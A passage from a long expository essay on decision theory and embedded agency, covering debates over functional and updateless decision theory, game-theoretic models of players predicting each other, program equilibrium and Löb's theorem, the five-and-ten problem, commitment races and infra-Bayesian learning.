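Dai answered that philosophers had the components but had not combined them. He had come across Meacham's and Spohn's papers and forgotten them. He said that cohesive decision theory does not treat the agent as an algorithm. He also pointed to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on FDT by Ben Levinstein and Soares in the *Journal of Philosophy*. It cites Meacham and Spohn, and its reviewers had not asked Levinstein and Soares to call their theory by an existing name. Kollin thought that combining Meacham's strategies with Spohn's version of CDT gives more or less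 UDT or FDT.

Dai seems right that the combination was new, and Kollin that philosophers had the updateless half first. The two groups also had some awareness of each other. While Yudkowsky was working on a forerunner of FDT, a LessWrong reader told him about Fisher's paper. Yudkowsky objected that Fisher chooses dispositions from outside, using a decision theory he has to assume, whereas an agent should be able to choose well directly. The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* criticised both Yudkowsky and Gauthier on the grounds that an act isn't reasonable merely because the disposition behind it brings rewards.

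Dai conceded the point about rigour. He and others had been unable to find an exact formulation of UDT without serious open problems, and he now sees it more as a promising direction than as a finished theory.

### The referee's report

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He separated his disagreement with the theory from his reasons for not recommending the paper, though one objection belongs to both.

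Schwarz's first objection concerns blackmail. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict her would leave her alone if she were the type to refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

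In his second case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and could avoid the misery by following CDT.

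The third objection is that an FDT agent has to suppose something mathematically false. If the function returns "one box", then "the function returns 'two boxes'" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". Mathematicians who suppose a falsehood in a proof accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. An agent that supposes the falsehood while remaining certain of arithmetic also violates the laws of probability. It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed, for example whether the function's outputs for other problems should stay the same.

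Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible. That would avoid supposing something mathematically impossible, but would also turn FDT into a theory of dispositions much like Fisher's. The third objection seems to me the most serious, because it concerns the part of FDT that was new. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these impossible suppositions as the main open question for their theory.

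Schwarz did not hold his disagreement with FDT against the paper. He writes that arguments in published papers rarely convince him, and he thought this paper made a significant point. But his report listed the third objection among the paper's faults, because Yudkowsky and Soares said so little about how to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He also objected that the paper switched between two questions, what would happen if the agent chose an act and what would happen if FDT always recommended that act. The paper claimed without good grounds that Joyce's derivation of CDT from axioms about preference carries over to FDT. It also made mistakes about the rival theories and didn't mention Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Fisher. Schwarz recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round.

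One reader replied that the blackmail case is contradictory if the blackmailer never errs, since he would not have threatened someone who refuses to pay. If he errs occasionally, people who follow FDT still do better on average because they seldom receive threats. Schwarz had meant a blackmailer who errs occasionally, and he agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average. He thinks it is fairer to test a theory across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. On that test, selfish agents generally do better with CDT.

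### The bomb in the left-hand box

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill described a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, which will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she simulated the agent and predicted that it would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that it would take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb there. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and the agent is alone in the universe.

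Under FDT, the agent should take the bomb. The policy of going left does harm only if the predictor errs, so its expected harm is the badness of burning to death multiplied by 10⁻²⁴. The policy of going right costs $100 every time. Going left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

Defenders reply that an agent should judge the policy over all the cases it covers, and that the agent in the story is in an almost impossibly rare one. A LessWrong user called dxu similarly argued that someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer is probably a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast, not a real victim. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Dxu's argument has some force if the predictor runs a detailed simulation, because the agent then can't easily tell whether it is inside one. It has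 much less force if the predictor works from notes about the agent's character.

The bomb case is a problem for updatelessness, and so for both FDT and the evidential version of Meacham's theory. Dai thinks such cases are a reasonable objection where people are concerned. Most people care especially about what happens to themselves, here and now, but UDT assigns utilities to whole histories, which doesn't allow for this. He is unsure whether he would pay the mugger himself, and more confident that people should build AIs that would. Kollin thinks discussions on LessWrong often confuse what is rational with what one should build. This distinction is close to the one between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure.

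### Updatelessness as commitment

A 2026 proposal gives up the claim that taking the bomb is rational, to try to end the stalemate, and treats updatelessness as a theory of commitment, separate from decision theory. Everyone agrees that an agent who expects blackmail should bind itself to refuse if it can. Under the proposal, the agent makes one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent that succeeds in this acts as FDT recommends, even in the bomb case, but can explain its action as keeping its earlier commitment.

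This makes the advice easier to understand, and Schwarz's own view is similar. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he writes that an agent that has bound itself to taking one box simply carries out its plan when the time comes, without deciding anything.

However, the general commitment doesn't settle what it would have been good to commit to. If another agent is similar but not identical, one still needs to know how much its choices would change with one's own, which FDT leaves open. Whether a commitment is good also depends on which beliefs are used to judge it. Suppose the mugger uses a distant digit of π in place of a coin. Once the agent has calculated the digit, it knows that the other result was never possible, so it will pay only if it judges the commitment by what it believed before the calculation. Whether people can bind themselves this firmly is a question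 for psychology. The proposal also predicts that its framing will eventually fail, because any full justification leads back to metaphysical questions about algorithms and unreal worlds.

Schwarz describes a case in which the choice of beliefs matters even for Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but those who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. An agent that is a one-boxer in the original problem therefore gains $999,000 if it meets the original predictor and loses $1,000,000 if it meets the one in the Revenge.

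One reader answered that the first kind of predictor is far more common, because people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character. That is plausible, but people learned it from experience, so an agent that ranks its commitments by the beliefs it had before observing anything can't use it.

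## What happens when reasoners try to predict each other?

In Newcomb's problem, only one side makes predictions, and the predictor can be as large and fast as the problem requires. Two similar agents cannot both have that advantage over each other. Suppose each tries to predict the other by running the other's program to the end, and then needs one more second to choose. If the first takes *a* seconds and the second takes *b*, then *a* must be at least *b* + 1 and *b* must be at least *a* + 1. No finite times satisfy both conditions, so neither agent ever finishes. The agents also cannot each store a complete copy of the other plus anything else, because each would have to be larger than the other.

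AIXI avoids this problem because none of the worlds it considers contains another AIXI. Game theorists cannot do the same, since a player's world consists largely of other players. They usually assumed that the players were already in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. This assumption did not explain how players come to know each other's strategies, and in the 1980s some economists began to model the players' reasoning.

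### The perfectly rational player

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, treated players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Each machine receives a full description of its opponent and then chooses a move. A perfectly rational machine would find the best reply to any opponent. Binmore argued that no machine can do this, because it would have to predict opponents perfectly while playing against them, and an opponent can exploit its predictions.

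In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose the mismatcher uses a perfectly rational machine, M. The matcher can use a machine that works out what M will do against it and copies that choice. Whatever M chooses, the pennies match and M loses, although the other choice would have won.

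M might instead calculate forever, and then the copying machine does too. The rules of the game don't cover this, so *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) gives each player a default move for when its machine never answers. If both defaults are heads, M loses in this case too. But with these defaults the copying machine matches every possible opponent, so the matcher does have a perfectly rational machine. Rubinstein points out that whether one exists depends on the game and on the default moves.

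Rubinstein doubts that this result does much to justify studying bounded rationality, and thinks that limits on time and memory cause the more interesting difficulties. But Binmore's argument is about Turing machines, which have unlimited time and memory, so it shows that a bigger computer would not by itself solve the problem of predicting other reasoners.

### Players with limited memory

Other economists studied much weaker players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Rubinstein uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

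| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player chooses a finite automaton to play for them. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state. For example, the "grim" strategy cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, which takes two states.

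If both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is for both to defect throughout. Each has reason to defect in round 100, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 99, and so on back to the start. But an automaton with fewer than 100 states cannot count to 100. If it ever defects against a grim opponent, its first defection must come before the last round. It gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to cooperate throughout.

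In 1985 Abraham Neyman proved that near-complete cooperation is possible even when the automata have enough states to count the rounds. His theorem requires the game to be long and the number of states to grow no faster than some polynomial in its length. The players begin by sending each other random messages, coded as sequences of moves, and punish anyone who fails to repeat a message correctly. Remembering the messages uses up the states a player would need to count to the end. Rubinstein finds this use of moves as a language artificial. He also doubts that people cooperate because they cannot count, and suspects instead that they don't reason backwards from the last round.

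Rubinstein's own 1986 model has no last round, and players prefer automata with fewer states when payoffs are equal. Two grim automata are then no longer in equilibrium, because neither ever defects and either player can save a state by removing the one that punishes. Patient players can still cooperate if both automata defect in the first round, cooperate afterwards, and return to their starting state if the other defects. Each player needs the defecting state for the first round, so the threat remains.

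These models limit the automata that play the game, but not the people who choose them. Rubinstein acknowledges that balancing payoffs against the number of states is in some ways harder than finding the best strategy without such a limit. Nachbar and Zame point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but there may be no automaton that can find it. As with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, a more powerful designer has to do the optimising.

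### Learning with a grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked in 1993 whether players could learn to predict each other during play. Their players repeat the same game forever, see every move, and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a probability distribution over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes's rule, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected total payoff, giving later rounds less weight. The players need not know each other's payoffs or believe the others are rational.

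The main assumption is that these beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give positive probability to the way the others really play. This is the realizability assumption, applied to other reasoners. Bayesian predictions then become accurate, and players who respond optimally to accurate predictions are close to equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, with probability 1, the players eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

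It is easy to find a small set of strategies that contains a best reply to any belief about which of them the opponent is using. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain day, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who is confident that her opponent will start defecting on day 10 should start on day 9, and that strategy is also in the set. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the set no longer contains the best reply to some beliefs. Adding that reply changes what the players should believe, which changes their best replies again. The players can't consider every strategy either, because there are uncountably many and no probability distribution can give them all positive probability.

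### Two negative results

In 1997 John Nachbar proved that a large class of games has no set of strategies with all of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set includes simple variations of its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomising strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
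- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

The theorem covers repeated games in which no move is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player can guarantee herself more if she sees the other player's move first. It therefore applies to matching pennies but not to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In matching pennies, two deterministic players cannot both learn to predict each other's next move and reply correctly, because both would then win nearly every round, and only one player can win each round.

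Randomising would solve this, but Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that rational players may have no reason to randomise. They assume that players maximise exactly and that the payoffs are changed by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. Suppose the matcher gets 1.001 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. She is willing to randomise only if she thinks her opponent's chance of playing heads is exactly 1/2.001, which would make her two options equally good. Such exact ties have probability zero, so both players act deterministically. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them chooses to lose when the other option would win. With probability 1, they neither learn to predict each other nor reach an equilibrium.

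### An oracle that can toss a coin

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a tool for avoiding these contradictions, called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Let T be such a program, which outputs 1 or 0, and let p be a fraction. The question (T, p) asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle O must satisfy

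$$P(T=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,p)=1,$$

$$P(T=0)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,p)=0.$$

If the probability that a program outputs 1 is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be false, but the oracle can answer 1 half the time and 0 half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed. Christiano's earlier work on self-knowledge allowed a similar small gap in what an agent knows about its own probabilities.

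The oracle also lets an agent choose between two actions. Let V(a) and V(b) be their expected values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(a)-V(b)+1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If a is better, the answer is yes and the agent takes a. If b is better, it takes b. If they are equally good, the oracle may choose at random, which costs the agent nothing. In matching pennies, this lets both players randomise evenly, with each player's randomness making the other indifferent.

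Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy. The set also contains the best strategies for Bayesian agents whose beliefs cover the whole set, so these agents can consider opponents as powerful as themselves. The oracle is not computable, but a program can approximate a suitable one by repeatedly revising its answers. Each answer converges to its correct value, though the program cannot compute how close it is at any given point.

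In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied the missing proof. They also explained how the solution avoids the two negative results. Its set of strategies lacks Nachbar's third property because some randomising strategies in the set have no suitable deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's argument does not apply because the set is countable, so payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

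Players who don't know the rules of their game may never reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two people who are playing matching pennies but don't know it. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The mismatcher wins one round in three and could win two in three by always playing tails. But each player is almost certain that any departure from their routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments and they never reach an equilibrium. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. If every player does this in a computable game that none of them knew at the start, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1.

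The weakest assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The oracle removes the need for each agent to be larger than the other, but no physical computer can fully provide it, which is a further problem for embedded agents.

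### Predicting oneself and others together

Meulemans and colleagues go a step further with agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. If such an agent has history h and considers action a, it updates the probability of each possible universe λ as if it had already taken the action:

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=\frac{w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'}w(\lambda'\mid h)\,\lambda'(a\mid h)}.$$

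Here λ(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a in universe λ. The agent then uses the updated probabilities to predict what it will observe next. The embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward when the agent predicts the results of every action this way.

Suppose such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against a program that may be a copy of itself. It gives a probability of 0.45 to both cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed outcomes. If it cooperates, the chance that the other does too is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and if it defects, the chance is 0.1. Then

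$$V(\text{cooperate})=0.9\times3+0.1\times0=2.7,$$

$$V(\text{defect})=0.1\times4+0.9\times1=1.3.$$

The agent cooperates. Under CDT, it would put the other's chance of cooperating at 0.5 in both cases, and so defect.

This is a version of evidential decision theory for a series of decisions. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current AI models already estimate conditional probabilities of this kind. They did not use functional decision theory because they considered it hard to formalise in their setting. They also require the agent to give every possible action a positive probability, so it can always evaluate taking the ten-dollar bill as well as taking the five.

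The agent's prior favours universes in which the other program resembles it, because the prior gives more weight to universes that a short program can describe, and a universe with two similar agents takes less code than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to the others'. However, the learning theorem guarantees accurate predictions only for actions the agent takes, so an agent that always defects may never find out whether its cooperation would have coincided with the other's.

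### Reading the other player's program

Players can cooperate without evidential reasoning if they can read each other's source code. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described programs that recognise copies of themselves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea as "program equilibrium", in which each player submits a program that reads the other program and then makes a single move.

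Let R be a program that cooperates if the other program is also R and defects otherwise. If both players submit R, each gets 3. If only one does, R defects and the other player gets at most 1, so both submitting R is an equilibrium. Defecting is still the better move whatever move the other player makes, but the players are choosing programs, and one program's move can depend on the other's text.

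R has to recognise its own text without containing a complete copy of it, since the copy would be as long as the whole program. In Rubinstein's solution, which follows Howard, R stores one passage and checks that the other program consists of that passage used twice, once as instructions and once as stored text.

But R defects against a program that does exactly the same thing if that program's text has one extra space. In 2014 a group that included Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

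Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem that each would wait forever for the other. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves φ, and both cooperate. Löb's theorem, which kept a robot from trusting its successor, here lets two programs cooperate even if different people wrote them in different styles. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because a sound system cannot prove that such a program cooperates. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could earn 4 by defecting. The same group designed a more complicated program that avoids this loss.

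The argument assumes an unlimited search for proofs. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length, which allows similar programs to cooperate on real computers if their limits are high enough.

In the same year, Caspar Oesterheld showed how programs can cooperate by simulating each other. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but random stopping ends the chain after 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects scores 4 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.15 on average, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. The method works only if each program can see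 and run the other's code.

### From economics to embedded agents

The grain of truth problem is the clearest case of economics contributing to a theory of embedded agents. Kalai and Lehrer contributed both the problem and the theorem that made it worth solving. Hutter listed it as an open question in 2009, and Leike and colleagues solved it using an oracle that researchers connected with MIRI had designed to handle self-reference.

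The transfer was possible largely because both fields studied the same mathematical object, a Bayesian agent choosing an endless series of actions. Leike and colleagues had to translate only a few terms, such as "strategy" to "policy" and "payoff" to "reward". The economists had also stated their assumptions precisely enough for later researchers to see which ones they could drop. And game theorists had to deal with one feature of embeddedness, that an agent's world contains other reasoners.

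Logicians took up program equilibrium for a similar reason. Economists had described a strategy as a program that reads another program, so logicians could apply theorems about proofs to it directly. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise connect Binmore's work to the contradictions that arise when an agent's environment refers to the agent. They also prove that two of their bounded agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

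Meulemans and colleagues based their new equilibria on Kalai and Lehrer's work and on the philosopher Spohn's 2003 "dependency equilibria", in which one player's choice can be evidence about another's. Wyeth and colleagues also contribute a result to economics. They see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to start with a Nash equilibrium strategy, since someone whose opponent usually plays rock should play paper. Their theorem shows how such players could still end up near an equilibrium by learning about each other.

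## Can the partial results be combined?

Each partial theory of embedded agency assumes something that another gives up. This makes it hard to build a general theory by taking an agent's beliefs from logical induction, its use of time from bounded optimality, and its choices from updateless or functional decision theory. The conflict already appears when an agent combines a rule for picking the better action with a logic that can prove facts about the agent itself.

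### Five dollars or ten?

The choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill is known as the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant write it as two programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe U returns 10 if the agent A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form

$$(A=5\to U=x)\ \wedge\ (A=10\to U=y),$$

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. A proof of P would make the agent take the five, which would make P true. The agent's proof system can verify this, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the five.

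The agent makes no logical mistake. P is true, but so is "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars", because the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent needs to know what it would get if it took the ten, and it can't learn that from this kind of "if". Thinking longer doesn't help, since the agent has no false belief to correct.

The result depends on which bill is the default. If the agent took the ten when it found a favourable proof and otherwise took the five, the same argument would lead it to take the ten. Another option is to act on the shortest proof about what both bills yield. This works here because it is easy to prove that each bill yields its face value. But if someone rewrites U to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the proof of this becomes longer while the spurious proof hardly changes, and the agent can go wrong again.

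### Partial repairs

An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own hardware can assign a value to an action it almost never takes, but that value may reflect only what happens when a cosmic ray hits its circuits. Uncertainty about which problem it faces doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still conclude that it should take the $5 if it does face that problem.

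A better repair is epsilon-exploration, which forces the agent to take a random action with some small probability ε. Over many similar choices, the agent learns what happens when it takes the ten-dollar bill. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

An agent can still learn the wrong lesson from exploration when somebody predicts what it will do. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. Suppose the job pays $100 a week and a theft brings in another $500. The interviewer may overlook a theft that happens at random once in a thousand weeks, so the agent learns that it earns $600 in weeks when it steals and $100 in other weeks. But the interviewer would never hire the agent if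 its policy were to steal.

A designer outside the problem can easily find the right answer by replacing one program with another and comparing the results, as bounded optimality does. An agent inside the problem can't treat its own program as an open choice. It needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if a computation returned something other than its actual output. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of them.

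### Where the assumptions conflict

The same difficulty affects functional decision theory (FDT), and other combinations fail for other reasons.

| Theory or argument | What it takes for granted | What an embedded agent faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch-book arguments | Prices and bets don't change the facts | Others can read its beliefs and act on them | Obeying the laws of probability can cost more |
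| Bounded optimality | Only behaviour matters, and a designer finds the best program | Predictors read the program, and the agent has to do the searching | The agent may settle on a bad policy |
| Updateless decision theory (UDT) | The earliest beliefs cover every possibility | It is still learning logic | There is no clear point at which to choose the policy |
| FDT | There is an answer to what would follow from a different output | It may be able to prove what its output is | It may rely on spurious conclusions |

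The robot and the lamp illustrate the conflict over Dutch books. Suppose the robot must quote prices for two $1 bets, one that the lamp will be on and one that it will be off. The technician switches the lamp on only if the price of "on" is below 50 cents. A bookmaker who knows this buys the winning bet from the robot and sells it the other. If the two prices add up to $1, as the laws of probability require, the robot loses at least $1. If it charges 50 cents for "on" and $1 for "off", it breaks those laws but loses only 50 cents. No prices avoid a sure loss here, so such a loss is no longer a sign of irrational beliefs.

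Under bounded optimality, the best program can still be defined as the one with the highest score, even when predictors can read the program. Finding that program is harder for an agent inside the environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 result by James Bell and co-authors about agents that learn the value of each action from experience. When rewards depend on the agent's policy, such agents can converge only to ratifiable policies and may never reach the best one.

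A small version of Newcomb's problem shows why. The transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the opaque box, but not its final choice, and fills that box with probability p. Taking one box then brings 10p dollars on average, and taking both brings 10p + 1. The agent learns that taking both is always better by $1, so it takes both more and more often until p reaches zero. It ends up with $1 a round, whereas always taking one box would have brought $10.

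FDT also doesn't specify how much the output of a program that is only similar to the agent's would change if the agent's output changed. Schwarz's objection to supposing a mathematical falsehood therefore applies to rough models of the agent as well as exact copies.

### When should an updateless agent stop thinking?

Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show why an agent might want to ignore what it has learned. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs 50 cents on average, while always hiding the card costs 25, so an updateless Alice hides even a low card.

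If a distant digit of π determines the card, Alice has to choose using the beliefs she had before calculating the digit, as in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses one. But her earlier beliefs also leave out other mathematics she needs, and if she goes back far enough, her beliefs about logic can be almost anything.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses it to choose a policy for how to use the conclusions of an inductor that runs for longer. This handles several problems that seemed to need full updatelessness, but according to the post, it probably won't provide the insight that a real solution would. The length of the first run is also still arbitrary. If it is too long, the agent learns facts it would have done better to ignore, and if it is too short, the agent may choose a foolish policy. *Doubts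 about Updatelessness* questions whether anything beyond this partial version is achievable.

More computing power can be a disadvantage. In Newcomb's problem with a slow predictor, a fast agent can work out what the predictor has put in the opaque box and take both boxes. If the predictor expects this, it leaves the opaque box empty. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, doubts that every such case is a fair test. She once joked about a "predictor" consisting of a single instruction to defect, with a code comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the agent will defect.

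### The problems that UDT opened

In 2023 Dai listed seven problems that had emerged from work on UDT, most of which he considered wide open. They included logical counterfactuals and how people, who cannot read their own source code, could reason about logical correlations with others. Dai also asked whether self-locating probabilities are really preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from.

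Values that refer to oneself raise another problem. Suppose a selfish agent is about to be copied and expects to be either copy with equal probability. The first copy will be able to take $10 for itself or give $30 to the second. Beforehand, the agent prefers giving, which is worth $15 to it on average, to taking, which is worth $5. Once it finds that it is the first copy, it prefers to take the $10. It therefore has a reason to change its values before it is copied. UDT avoids the conflict only by leaving such values out, and Dai doesn't know how the theory should apply to people who have them.

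He also pointed out that a causal decision theorist can benefit from being among updateless agents. Suppose 90 per cent of a population follows UDT and the rest follows CDT, and random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once without knowing each other's theory. With the payoffs used for the repeated game, UDT agents cooperate and average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. A CDT agent therefore has no reason to switch to UDT. One reader replied that any agent would like others to believe, wrongly, that their choices are correlated with its own. That explains the advantage, but it doesn't show that UDT is an improvement from the CDT agent's point of view.

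Commitment races make it even harder to decide when to stop thinking. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and so give in to any threat they believe. These agents have a reason to commit before they learn what others have committed to. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver who is 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve expects 2.35 from going straight and 1.95 from swerving. If she thinks further, she may discover that the other driver is committed to going straight, and then she will have to swerve. So she commits to going straight at once, and if the other driver reasons the same way, they crash.

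Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents would not get into such races. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one demands $6 when the other considers $5 fair. The second can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the first expects less than $5 and gains nothing by demanding more. Dai doesn't know how to extend this answer to a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agrees that he hasn't derived it from first principles. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic about superintelligent agents, and disputes the claim that they would have to commit so quickly. Whether agents can avoid these races matters for UDT because choosing a policy early amounts to making many commitments at once.

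### Putting learning first

In the discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy argues that decision theorists are wrong to split the problem by assuming a model of the world and then asking how to choose with it. In her view, a type of model is meaningful only together with an algorithm for learning models of that type. Demski agrees that learning a model and choosing with it should be studied together.

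Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, treats them together. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set Ψ of probability distributions, and the agent judges a reward f by the worst of them:

$$\mathbb E_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb E_\mu[f].$$

A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a household robot might have good probabilities for how a cup falls but know only a range of things people might do. This suits an agent too small to model everything.

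Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove when such an agent can learn. Each model M specifies a set of possible distributions for every action, and the environment may choose among them adversarially. Let f^M(a) be the worst expected reward that M allows for action a. The agent's regret over T rounds is

$$\max_{\theta\models M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big),$$

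where θ ranges over the environments that M permits. This is how far the agent may fall short of the reward it could have guaranteed had it known M. Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds that together determine for which classes of models regret can grow more slowly than T, as some power of T below 1. The average shortfall per round then approaches zero. One of the agent's models must still be true, but a true model can now be very incomplete. The algorithm behind the upper bound is not computationally efficient, so the theory makes the agent's hypotheses smaller without ensuring that the agent itself is small.

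Kosoy argues that incomplete models also handle a case where EDT goes wrong. Suppose a house has a 1 per cent chance each year of termite damage costing $100,000. A predictor sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay. Owners who receive the letter and pay never have termites, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying doesn't prevent termites. An owner who always pays receives the letter in 99 years out of 100 and loses an average of $1,990 a year, including termite damage, while one who never pays loses $1,000. One incomplete model assumes only that the chance of termites is 1 per cent whatever happens. It guarantees that an agent that refuses to pay will lose no more than $1,000 a year on average, so the agent learns to refuse. A rival model in which paying prevents termites gives a much weaker guarantee,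 because the letter may never come.

Infra-Bayesian updating also preserves some of what UDT was meant to achieve. A hypothesis carries a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant b. After an observation L, with g as the agent's reward over a whole history, it becomes

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)g)\big),$$

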